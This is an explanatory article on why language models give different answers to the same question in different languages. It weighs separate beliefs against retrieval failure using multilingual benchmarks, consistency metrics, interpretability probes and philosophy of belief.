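# Language models that answer differently in different languages: inconsistent beliefs or different meanings?

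## What is observed, and five ways to explain it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in dozens of languages. The same model can answer the same question differently depending on the language of the question (the prompt language). This happens with both matters of fact and matters of opinion, and it affects anyone who relies on a chatbot in a language other than English. It also raises the question of whether a model that gives two answers has two beliefs, has one belief that it sometimes fails to express, or means different things by its words in different languages.

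In an invented example, someone asks a model in English, "Is Shinto a religion?", and the model answers "yes". Someone else asks it in Japanese whether Shinto is a *shūkyō*, the usual dictionary word for "religion", and the model answers "no". A professional translator says the two questions are the same.

At least five things affected each reply. The first is what the model takes to be true about Shinto. The second is what the words mean, since *religion* and *shūkyō* may not cover quite the same things. The third is whom the model takes to be asking, presumably a Japanese reader if the question is in Japanese. The fourth is how the model tends to answer questions of that form on any topic. The fifth is chance, because the model samples its words from a probability distribution and might have given the other answer on another run.

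Chance can make a single pair of answers differ, but it cannot explain a difference between English and Japanese answers that persists over hundreds of runs. Such a difference has five possible explanations. The model may have learned two different beliefs, or it may have one belief that it cannot always access. The other three are differences in meaning, audience and manner of answering.

- The model holds separate beliefs in the two languages, because English text taught it that Shinto is a religion and Japanese text taught it that Shinto is custom. The two answers then contradict each other, and each reports faithfully what the model learned in that language.
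- The model has one belief and fails to retrieve it in one of the languages. "Yes" is what it has stored about Shinto, and the Japanese "no" is a guess that came out when the stored answer didn't.
- The words differ in meaning, a *concept shift*: a word and its accepted translation apply to different things. If *shūkyō* suggests a creed that people join, while *religion* also takes in shrines and festivals, then "yes" and "no" are both correct.
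- The model adapts to the speaker it presumes. It treats the Japanese wording as a sign of a Japanese reader, and it might well answer "no" in English too if the reader mentioned living in Osaka.
- The difference lies in the question or in the way of replying. The model may have an *answer habit*, such as leaning towards "no" in Japanese regardless of content, or the translation may have changed the question without the translator noticing.

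Several of these explanations can hold at once, even for a single question. The two answers alone don't show which ones apply. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) points out that a model can change its "yes" while keeping the same judgment. Philosophers have long doubted that belief and meaning can be separated at all, while survey researchers test for measurement invariance, which is whether a question works the same way in two languages.

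### How large the differences are

That depends a lot on the model. In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3 8B, a small open model, to explain Mendel's laws of inheritance. Its 365-word English answer named all three laws, but its 85-word Hindi answer listed only a "second" and a "third" law and got the content wrong.

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, gave eight open models 1,500 claims, half of them true and half false, in identical form in eight languages. When the models had judged a claim correctly in English, they got it wrong in other languages 15.7% of the time. The worst case, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, rated a true claim above a false one 86% of the time in English but 52% in Arabic, which is close to chance. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared 30 models in six languages and found that larger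 models were more accurate, but several of those still performed unevenly across languages.

Opinions show a similar spread. Swiss voters receive an official booklet on each referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which spares a researcher the translating. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave eight models the booklet summaries for 48 votes and asked for a yes or a no. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.8%, but Llama 4 Maverick managed only 58.3% and Mistral Large 50%. (Barmettler dropped refusals from the count, and Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions.)

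Even the best models still answer some questions differently in different languages. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on 18 value dilemmas in Korean and English. Depending on the model, between two and six of the 18 choices changed with the language. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven disputes between countries with different languages, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The models' stances reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases.

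### One set of weights, and answers drawn by chance

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers adjust them until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. The model uses the same weights for all the languages in the collection, rather than a separate set for each.

Training text is unevenly divided among languages. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) reports that Spanish made up 4.47% of one 2026 crawl from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages often used for training, while Indonesian made up 1.01% and Persian 0.88%. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) observes that people write most facts down in only one or a few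 languages. A model that answers a Japanese question about a Swiss village has probably had to transfer the fact from German.

Sharing the weights makes such transfer possible, but training doesn't require it. A model gets better at predicting Japanese text by continuing a sentence about Shinto the way Japanese writers would, and better at predicting English text by continuing it the way English writers would. It isn't rewarded for making the two agree. So it is not very surprising that *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts et al., 2026) describes models that have a great deal of knowledge from mostly English text but often fail to express it reliably in other languages.

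Luck also affects the answer. At each step the model gives every possible token *i* a score *s<sub>i</sub>*, and the program picks a token at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. A low temperature favours the top-scoring token, and at zero the program always picks it. Developers usually leave some randomness in, because text made only of the most likely tokens tends to be flat and repetitive.

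Suppose the model answers "yes" to the Shinto question 60% of the time in both languages. Language then makes no difference, but one run in English and one in Japanese will still disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness but can exaggerate a small difference. If "yes" has a probability of 52% in English and 48% in Japanese, the model will say "yes" in English and "no" in Japanese on every run, making a four-point gap look like a contradiction.

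A model can also settle on a wrong answer at temperature zero. Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti was established, a fact from a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi. The right answer is 1992. At temperature zero the model said 1986 every time, while at its normal setting the answers scattered by about eight years around an average of 1991.7. Piratla and colleagues propose asking ten times and combining the answers. For an estimated 90 to 95% of the questions in their two tests, the combined answers in the two languages were about the same. They argue that the model mostly has the same knowledge in both languages but is less confident in one. That would still be an effect of language, but a much milder one than two conflicting beliefs.

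Another precaution is to ask twice in the *same* language and use that disagreement as a baseline. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) did this for the steps models take when solving a task with tools, rather than for their answers. At a temperature of 0.5, agreement averaged 0.70 between two runs in the same language and 0.60 between runs in different languages, where 1 would mean identical steps. At temperature zero, same-language agreement rose to 0.84, while cross-language agreement barely changed, reaching 0.61. In this task, at least, randomness had been hiding part of the effect of language.

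### What a "stated belief" is

A *stated belief* is what a model asserts in reply to a question, with no assumption of a lasting inner state behind it. The term is safer than phrases like "what the model takes to be true", which imply more than anyone can currently show. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define it similarly, as a response *y* to a question *x* about what the model believes, drawn from a distribution *p*(*y* | *x*). They add that an inner belief may not match the statement, just as people don't always tell a pollster what they think. Stated beliefs can also change fairly easily without any change of language. In their experiments, GPT-5 shifted on 54.7% of its stated beliefs about moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model.

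The term leaves open whether a model really has beliefs. On one philosophical view, which *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) applies to language models, a stable pattern in outward behaviour is enough to count as a belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use a related idea to measure belief. They treat it as a *latent variable*, a quantity that can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from its effects.

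In one study, researchers gave models 16 different requests about each of 500 cases, asking them to state a probability, make a decision, or accept or refuse a bet. The cases came from three fields, one of which was deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease. The researchers then checked whether a single number per case, the supposed degree of belief, could predict the replies. For the most capable models it did well, ranking pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. One could run the same test with some of the requests in Japanese. If a single number no longer predicted the replies well, that would be evidence for separate beliefs, though a concept shift could produce the same result.

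It is also unclear whether the believer would be the trained model, a single conversation with it, or a character it plays. If the believer is a character, and a Japanese prompt brings out a different character than an English prompt does, then "separate beliefs" and "adaptation to the speaker" seem to describe the same thing.

### Consistency is not accuracy

*Cross-lingual consistency* measures how often a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages, whether or not the answer is right. It is hard to infer from accuracy in each language. Resck and colleagues imagine a model that scores 60% in each of two languages but fails on entirely different questions. It gets 40% of the questions wrong in the first language and another 40% wrong in the second, so it gets only 20% right in both.

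How much the errors overlap makes all the difference. Here is the same 60% model on yes/no questions:

| Errors in the two languages | Right in both | Right in one only | Wrong in both | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same question | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Unrelated to each other | 36% | 48% | 16% | 52% |
| Always on the same question | 60% | 0% | 40% | 100% |

The bottom row shows a model that is perfectly consistent but wrong two times in five. (With more than two options, the last column could be lower, since a model can give two different wrong answers.) *MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, counts matching wrong answers as consistent, which is reasonable because they suggest that the model draws on something shared across languages.

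The more accurate a model is in two languages, the less often its answers can differ between them. A model that is 95% accurate in both must be right in both on at least 90% of questions. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore compares methods for improving consistency only within groups of questions where the two answers are both right, both wrong, or one right and one wrong. Otherwise, a method that only made the model more accurate would get credit for making it more consistent.

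*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent collection of questions, contains over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, largely from local exams, each paired with a machine translation into English. GPT-5.5 got 77.5% right in the original languages and 71.3% in English. From these averages alone, the share of questions it got right in both versions could be anywhere from 48.8% to 71.3%.

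A model can also be consistent because it favors one answer. In Barmettler's referendum test, Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 6% of the proposals in German, 17% in French, 10% in Italian and 13% in Romansh. It gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of the proposals, but a model voting at random at those rates would do so on about 61%. For GPT-5.4, which voted yes about half the time, the same calculation gives 13%, and the actual figure was 97.9%. GPT-5.4's consistency is therefore evidence of how it handled the proposals, while a good part of Grok's reflects only a tendency to vote no.

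### Questions of fact and questions of opinion

If a question has one right answer and its words mean the same in both languages, a model that gives two different answers is wrong in at least one language, and the answer key shows which. A question of opinion has no answer key, and both answers may be defensible. Researchers can test whether the difference persists over repeated runs, and whether it depends on the language itself or on something the language suggests, such as the speaker's country.

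Many factual questions have more than one right answer, though. The answer to a driving-test question about speed limits, for example, depends on the country. On such questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 75.9% in the original language and 67.7% in English translation, according to Romanou and colleagues. On questions where the country is irrelevant, such as mathematics, it scored 77.0% and 76.0%. One plausible explanation is that the original language helps the model work out which country's law the question is about, although translation errors could also have lowered its English score. If the first explanation is right, the model should sometimes answer differently in different languages.

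Other facts have several right answers, like the nationality of someone with two passports. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked four models the same factual questions repeatedly in six languages and compared the distributions of answers between languages, using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance averaged 0.13 for capital cities and 0.41 for people's occupations. If a model calls someone a poet in one language and a politician in another, the answers may both be correct. Small samples always differ a bit by chance, so the difference between the two averages is more informative than either average alone.

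*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) asked models opinion questions, varying the prompt language separately from the country the user claimed to come from. Writing in the user's native language pushed Claude's answers further towards collectivist values and Gemini's away from them, and there is no answer key to show which model is right. Sometimes the prompt supplies a standard for judging the answer. Resck and colleagues describe a model that is told the user is British but names Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. Either writer is an acceptable answer to a question of taste, but the model did not take the user's stated nationality into account.

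A question meant to elicit an opinion may also turn into a question of fact. GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual outcome in 97.9% of the Swiss referenda, and Barmettler concedes that the model may have memorized the results. That would also help explain why its answers were so consistent across four languages. For the models with known release dates, the match with real outcomes did not drop significantly for votes held after release, but there were few such votes.

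## The view that the model holds different beliefs in different languages

The case for separate beliefs is strongest on questions that mean nearly the same thing in every language. *Religion* and *shūkyō* may cover different things, but a question about where a named person was born leaves little room for such differences. Suppose that, on every run, a model says in Polish that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and in Korean that she was born in Paris. It is hard to find a difference in meaning between the two questions, and there is no reason to think that Korean readers would prefer Paris as the answer. A person who answered this way would seem to hold two different beliefs, and nothing in a model's training rules out the same split in a model.

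The obvious objection is that nobody can believe both. Some philosophers think that people do this sort of thing all the time.

### One believer, several bodies of belief

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), the philosopher David Lewis described inconsistent beliefs he had once held about Princeton. He believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. Lewis explained that his beliefs had broken into overlapping fragments. Different fragments guided him in different situations, and he never used all of them at once. When he finally considered the three beliefs together, he changed his mind about the directions.

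On this picture, a person believes whatever at least one fragment contains. Someone can therefore believe a claim and also believe its negation without believing the two joined by "and". This matters because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, and Lewis didn't believe everything. Andy Egan argued in "Seeing and Believing" (2008) that fragmentation can even be an advantage. If a creature's senses sometimes automatically give it false beliefs, it is better off when those beliefs affect only one fragment.

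On this view, the believer is the single set of weights, and the prompt language determines which fragment of its beliefs is active. Answers should therefore be consistent within a language, but they may differ stably between languages, and a fact learned in one language may not be available in the others. The Korean fragment could contain a conflicting claim about Curie or nothing about her at all.

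### RankC, and what happens to an inserted fact

An older way to measure agreement was to count how often a model answered the same question correctly in two languages. A weak model scores badly even if its answers in the two languages always match, because it is seldom right in either. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) proposed ranking-based consistency (RankC), a measure that separates agreement from accuracy, in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*.

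RankC compares whole rankings instead of single answers. Each question comes with a list of *M* candidate answers, the same in both languages, and the model's probabilities put them in order. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) sets out the calculation. For each depth *j* from 1 to *M*, *P@j* is the share of the top *j* candidates that the two rankings have in common. RankC is a weighted average of these shares:

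RankC = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>* × *P@j*, where *w<sub>j</sub>* = exp(*M* − *j*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*M* − *k*)

Each position in the ranking counts about 37% as much as the one above it. With four candidates, the weights are roughly 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the Polish ranking is Warsaw, Paris, Kraków, Lyon and the Korean ranking swaps Warsaw and Paris, the top answers differ but the top two, top three and top four contain the same cities, so RankC is 0.36. If both rankings start with Warsaw and the Korean one reverses the other three cities, RankC is 0.85. Two identical rankings score 1 even if both put Lyon first.

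Two unrelated orderings of the same four cities score 0.38 on average, not zero, because the lists must overlap somewhere. That is slightly higher than the score for the pair with Warsaw and Paris swapped. A RankC of 0.6 therefore shows less agreement than it appears to.

Qi and colleagues found some pairs of languages that agreed well despite low accuracy, which the older count had missed. According to the summary of their results in *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (2024), larger models knew more facts in most languages but were no more consistent. Qi and colleagues also inserted a small number of new facts into a model in English through model editing, which changes what the model has stored. Their abstract reports that a new fact reached only the languages that had a high RankC with English.

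That is close to what the fragment picture predicts, and it is stronger evidence than a comparison of scores because the researchers knew exactly which fact they had inserted and in which language. However, the sample was small, and the models date from 2023 or earlier. An edit might also change how a model completes a certain English phrase without changing anything that should count as knowledge.

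### PolyFact

The PolyFact test by von Rad and colleagues is newer and much larger. It contains 58,807 facts from Wikidata, a public database, written as four-option questions in 12 languages, with 2,039 of the facts set aside for testing. They tested two models with about 7 billion parameters each, OLMo-2, which was trained mostly on English, and Qwen-2.5, which was trained on a broader mix of languages.

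| | OLMo-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, average of nine well-documented languages | 46.7% | 54.2% |
| Right, average of Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili | 37.5% | 42.3% |
| Right in all 12 languages | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| Consistently wrong in all 12 languages | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| RankC (out of 100) | 57.3 | 62.4 |

Agreement across all 12 languages is a strict test, since one differing answer in any language counts as a failure. Even so, these figures are very low for facts as ordinary as those in Wikidata.

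Von Rad and colleagues then fine-tuned both models, training them further on correct answers in every language. Of the four training methods they compared, this one raised accuracy on PolyFact the most. On OLMo-2, accuracy rose by about 4 points, but RankC fell by 0.6 and the share of facts it got right in all 12 languages rose by only 0.1. They take this as a sign that OLMo-2 had memorised the question format separately in each language without consolidating its knowledge. A believer with a separate set of beliefs for each language would behave in much the same way.

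In Qwen-2.5, by contrast, the same training raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points, RankC by 3.3 and the share of questions answered correctly in every language by 3.4. The differences between languages seem to depend on the model's original training data. They can also be reduced by training both models to produce similar probability distributions for parallel questions, which raised RankC by 5.9 points in each.

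It is hard to read any of these results as evidence of belief, because four-option questions force a model to pick an answer even when it has no idea. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random, then OLMo-2 knew about 29% of the facts in the nine well-documented languages and 17% in the other three, and every disagreement between two languages involved at least one guess. That assumption contradicts the separate-belief view but is consistent with the accuracy figures.

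### Facts that only one Wikipedia records

A more direct test uses facts that a model has probably met in one language only. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages and had at least 100 views in 2023. Google's Gemini wrote a question from each article, and human annotators checked the questions and their translations. Their example is the question of who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who has an article only in the German Wikipedia. The finished set has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. (A missing Wikipedia article doesn't prove that a model never read about the subject in that language, and Goldman and colleagues treat it only as an approximation.)

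The overall score counts a question as solved in a language only if the model also answers it correctly in the original language. The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the original language that the model also answers correctly in other languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored just over 41% overall and 65% on transfer, and GPT-4o scored 38.8% and 67%. When these models could state a fact in the original language, they failed to state it in another about a third of the time. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score for individual language pairs ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian, on at most 16 questions).

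The models could understand the questions well enough. With the relevant passage in the prompt, still in its original language, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 94.3% of the questions correctly. Without the passage it answered 34.5% correctly, and just naming the passage's language raised this to 41.4%.

Later results are better, but partly because the models are more accurate overall. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* that the transfer score rises with general accuracy. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time in either language. When it is right in the first language, it will be right in the second only 30% of the time. The transfer score will then suggest that 70% of its knowledge failed to transfer, even though the model treats the two languages alike.

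They therefore asked each question ten times per language and compared success rates. Their HAT score (for Hardness Adjusted Transfer) is the slope of the best line through zero when the success rate in the other languages is plotted against the rate in the original. Equal performance gives 100. These are some of their results on ECLeKTic:

| Model | Right in the other languages | Transfer score | HAT score |
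|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.4% | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 29.4% | 44.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.5% | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% | 67.0 | 73.5 |

From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, the transfer score rose by 12 points, but the HAT score rose by only 3, which is within the margin of error. Bajpai and colleagues say progress on ECLeKTic has stalled. That may be a little harsh, since the median HAT score is 65 for models with older training data and 75 for those with newer data. Even in the best model they tested, some loss between languages remains after correcting for accuracy.

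The loss also depends on the script and the type of question. Across all 20 model versions, the HAT score averaged 79 when the two languages shared a script and 62 when they didn't. On school mathematics, the script made almost no difference (89.6 against 89.1). Unlike mathematics problems, ECLeKTic questions nearly always require obscure names.

### An Arabic name in an English sentence

The simplest version of the fragment picture, with one fragment per prompt language, doesn't fit well with recent models, many of which write out their thinking before they answer. On ECLeKTic, about 95% of Gemini 3 Flash's thinking was in English, whatever the language of the question. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports the same pattern in five models, except that two of them did some of their thinking in Chinese when prompted in Chinese. The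 prompt language still affects the answers, though it should hardly matter if the English fragment does the thinking every time.

Perhaps the model's beliefs vary instead with the name used for a thing. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) tested this almost in isolation. They took unfinished English sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of", and replaced only the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages. They then compared the model's five likeliest continuations with those for the all-English sentence. Because the rest of the sentence stayed in English, a mistranslated question can't explain a difference, and the model is less likely than usual to be adapting its answer to a presumed foreign reader.

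Ai and colleagues found that agreement was lower for languages that differ from English in script, family or region. Script mattered most in two of the three types of model they tried, and larger models did only a little better. They also ran the sentences with the subject deleted. The scores for Arabic and Tamil names were about as low at each layer as the scores for no name.

This last comparison is evidence against contrary beliefs. A model with a false belief about Paris under its Tamil name should give an answer that fits that belief. These models behaved more as if they didn't recognize the Tamil name. But an unfamiliar spelling doesn't always prevent a correct answer. Piratla and colleagues mention a question about Pavagadh, a Hindu holy site whose name they found online only in Hindi, English and Korean, and almost every language version got the right answer.

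Ai and colleagues base their argument on the philosopher Gottlob Frege. What a sentence conveys depends on what its parts refer to, and the Tamil and English names refer to the same city, so a consistent model should draw on the same knowledge for both. But Frege also held that two names for one thing can differ in *sense*, the way each presents it. Someone who doesn't realise that the morning star and the evening star are the same planet can believe different things about each. So the shared reference shows that a model should treat the names alike if it knows they refer to the same city, but not that a model that fails to do so has contradicted itself.

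### A contrary belief, or a guess?

A model that gives a wrong answer in Japanese may hold a contrary belief, no belief, or the right belief weakly. Asking the same question many times helps to tell these apart. The answers should cluster around one wrong answer if the belief is contrary, scatter widely if there is no belief, and scatter around the right answer if the belief is weak.

Piratla and colleagues found that combined answers were about the same in around 90% of ECLeKTic cases, which fits the last pattern. Contrary beliefs could then explain only some of the remaining tenth, which would also include blind guesses and errors in the test itself. However, they averaged the answers from all 11 other languages before comparing the result with the original, which could hide some contrary beliefs. A firm wrong answer in Japanese alone, for example, would shift the average only slightly.

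For questions whose answer is a year, they also compared pairs of languages, using the most frequent of ten answers in each language. The more confident a model was in the original language, the more often the two answers matched, and for the most confident answers the gap nearly disappeared. At least for facts of this sort, a model seldom seems to hold a firm belief in one language and a firm contrary belief in another.

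Separate beliefs are most plausible where texts in the two languages give different answers, for instance about who invented a machine or which side started a battle. Neither ECLeKTic nor PolyFact selects for such facts. ECLeKTic deliberately picks subjects that only one language community writes about, so there is little or no Japanese text that could have taught a model a different answer about a German dubbing actor. Models' failures on these benchmarks are mostly evidence of missing or inaccessible knowledge, which is compatible with fragmentation but provides little evidence about whether the model holds contradictory beliefs.

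A wrong answer alone doesn't show that a model holds a contrary belief. Suppose someone asks a model in Japanese who dubs Brad Pitt in German, and it names the wrong actor, say Brandt. If the model believes this, it should also name Brandt when the question is reworded, and give him a high probability, well above any other candidate's. It should also make the inferences that follow from the belief. For example, if asked in Japanese whose voice German audiences hear in *Fight Club*, it should say Brandt's. Each question needs a fresh conversation, because otherwise the model may only be staying consistent with its previous reply. A guess would probably fail at least one of these tests. The studies above give some evidence about confidence but don't test further inferences, so models may hold contrary factual beliefs, but this hasn't been shown.

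### Does a model have to agree with itself?

If a model passed all those tests in both languages, it would be natural to call it irrational. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether it makes sense to call a language model that. They distinguish being irrational, or falling short of the norms of reason, from being arational, or not being subject to those norms at all, as a toaster is not. The norms at issue are coherence norms, such as the rule against believing both a claim and its negation.

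The argument starts from the claim that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. If a model has only learned to predict text, the function of its internal states is instead to match the text. The text contradicts itself, so a model that reproduces the contradictions is working correctly. On this account, a merely pre-trained model that follows Polish writers in Polish and Korean writers in Korean is not defective, and it doesn't have beliefs in the first place.

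Hofweber and colleagues argue that when developers train a model further to be truthful, typically by rewarding answers that human raters approve of, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for, so that these states can be beliefs and coherence norms apply to them. They allow that other methods could also work, such as connecting a model to cameras or training it on text chosen for being true. The chatbots people use do get this further training for truthfulness, so a stable contradiction between two languages could count as a real fault in them.

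They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim *p*. Ask "Is it the case that *p*?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, and do the same for no. The strength of belief, or credence, is then

cr(*p*) = yes / (yes + no)

The formula ignores evasive replies, so a model that gives 60% to "yes" and its equivalents, 20% to "no" and 20% to evasions has a credence of 60/80, or 0.75. If the same question in Korean, with the Korean words for yes and no, gave 0.2, the model would have two credences in one claim, which would violate the laws of probability. Hofweber and colleagues note that the formula captures only what a model reveals in its answers and would fail for a model able to lie. A general tendency to answer "no" in Korean would also distort the result.

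Proponents of truthful training acknowledge that raters reward what they believe is true and may be mistaken. This problem gets worse with several languages. If Polish and Korean raters disagree about an event, rewarding a model for satisfying both groups could teach it the contradiction that coherence norms forbid.

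## The view that the model has one belief and fails to retrieve it in some languages

On the retrieval view, a model that answers a question correctly in Polish but not in Korean has stored the fact once, and the Korean question fails to retrieve it. Similarly, people sometimes know a name but can't produce it until someone gives them the first letter. If this view is right, a hint should help the model answer in Korean even when the hint doesn't contain the answer.

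Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, describe recall as a process with three steps. For a Korean question about where Marie Curie was born, they would go like this:

1. The model maps the Korean spelling of her name to a representation that it also uses for the Polish spelling. If this fails, it is dealing with an unfamiliar name and has to guess.
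2. It recalls that she was born in Warsaw. If it never learned this, it should get the question wrong in Polish too.
3. It produces the Korean word for Warsaw. If this fails, it may name another city or reply in the wrong language, even though it had recalled the right one.

A missing fact should cause errors in every language. This account therefore attributes the differences between languages to the mapping of names and the wording of the answer.

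### A shared space for concepts

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes on an altered list. Wendler and colleagues (2024) examined the activations with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. In Llama 2, English words tended to appear in the middle layers, before words in the requested language. Many people concluded that language models "think in English".

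That seems to depend on the training data. According to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), Llama 2's training text was 89% English, and models built for Japanese default to their main training language rather than English.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages and broke their activations down into features, components that each respond to a particular kind of content. They measured how evenly each feature was active across the languages. Features were mostly specific to one language in the early layers, shared in the middle layers, and more specific again in the late layers. The pattern was the same whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text. It also appeared in a model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, so models can develop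 a shared space that isn't based on English.

Harrasse and colleagues also looked at why models still do worse outside English. They found that the shared clusters in the middle layers were weaker, and so were the late features that produce words in the right language. They also found that Arabic words often reach the model in small fragments, so its first few layers mostly reassemble words.

How English the shared space appears depends partly on the method used to measure it. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares three ways of reading the same activations: the logit lens, a "tuned" lens that applies a learned correction first, and a method that compares each activation to those typical of text in each language. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the comparison method did.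 The tuned lens favoured the language of the question, possibly because its correction pulls everything towards the final output. Nobody can observe a model's true internal language, so Bayazit and colleagues don't say which method is right. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Languages also don't merge completely. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that the activations for five languages moved closer together towards the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, but Japanese and Korean never fully joined the rest. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on English alone with models trained on English and a second language. Adding the second language changed the relative positions of English concepts by more than the usual variation between training runs.

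There is good evidence that languages share a model's middle layers, but mixed evidence that those layers work in English. Sharing also doesn't prove that the model stores each fact only once. It could have a single representation of Marie Curie and still connect it to different cities, depending on which language features are active.

### Truth probes across languages

Researchers can look for the belief more directly by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to tell true statements from false ones. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that such probes work on sets of statements they weren't trained on. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording alone could explain this, and found that a classifier given only the words did little better than chance on most of the datasets.

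There is less evidence across languages. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) translated English questions and answers into French, Bangla and Amharic and used probes to detect answers the model had made up. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) describes the transfer from English to those three languages as strong. Probes for grammatical correctness transfer less evenly. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes trained on English worked to some extent in six other languages, including Japanese and Chinese, but those trained on other languages transferred less well.

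Successful transfer suggests that models mark truth in a similar way in different languages, but they may still mark different claims as true in each. A probe trained on Polish statements could work well in Korean and still indicate that the model treats "Curie was born in Paris" as true in Korean. To test the retrieval view, one would apply the same probe to both versions of a claim on which the model's answers conflict. If the probe indicated Warsaw in both languages but the model still answered "Paris" in Korean, the error would occur between recalling the fact and stating it.

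### What an English name recovers

Liu and colleagues tested the mapping of names by having models translate them. They took 2,619 facts, such as that the capital of France is Paris, in 17 languages. Twelve open models had to translate the subject (France) and the answer (Paris) between every pair of languages. The *alignment* of two languages is the share of correct translations, averaged over both directions. Liu and colleagues then asked the models for the facts themselves and measured consistency as

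consistency = facts right in both languages / facts right in at least one

Across the 136 language pairs, consistency correlated at more than 0.7 with the alignment of subjects and more than 0.5 with the alignment of answers. Some correlation was bound to appear, because a model that is better at French than at Hebrew will translate more French names and also answer more French questions, even if trouble with names isn't why it does worse in Hebrew.

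The results for individual facts are also less clear than they look. Liu and colleagues counted a fact as aligned if the model translated its subject or its answer correctly in at least one direction. Models answered unaligned facts correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time. But Gemma 3 12B aligned over 99% of the facts and got only 64% right in both languages. Presumably it didn't know some of the others in any language.

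The better evidence comes from changing the prompt. Liu and colleagues added the English name in brackets after the subject and left the rest of the question alone, so that a Japanese question about France's capital contained both the Japanese name and "France". These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Consistency, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.78 → 0.83 |
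| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.39 → 0.55 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.27 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.28 |

The name closed roughly a fifth to a third of the gap to perfect consistency in the four larger models. It helped most in OLMo 2 13B, which learned mainly from English text. The smallest OLMo model barely improved, perhaps because it had little to retrieve. Replacing the original name with the English one also helped most models, but slightly less.

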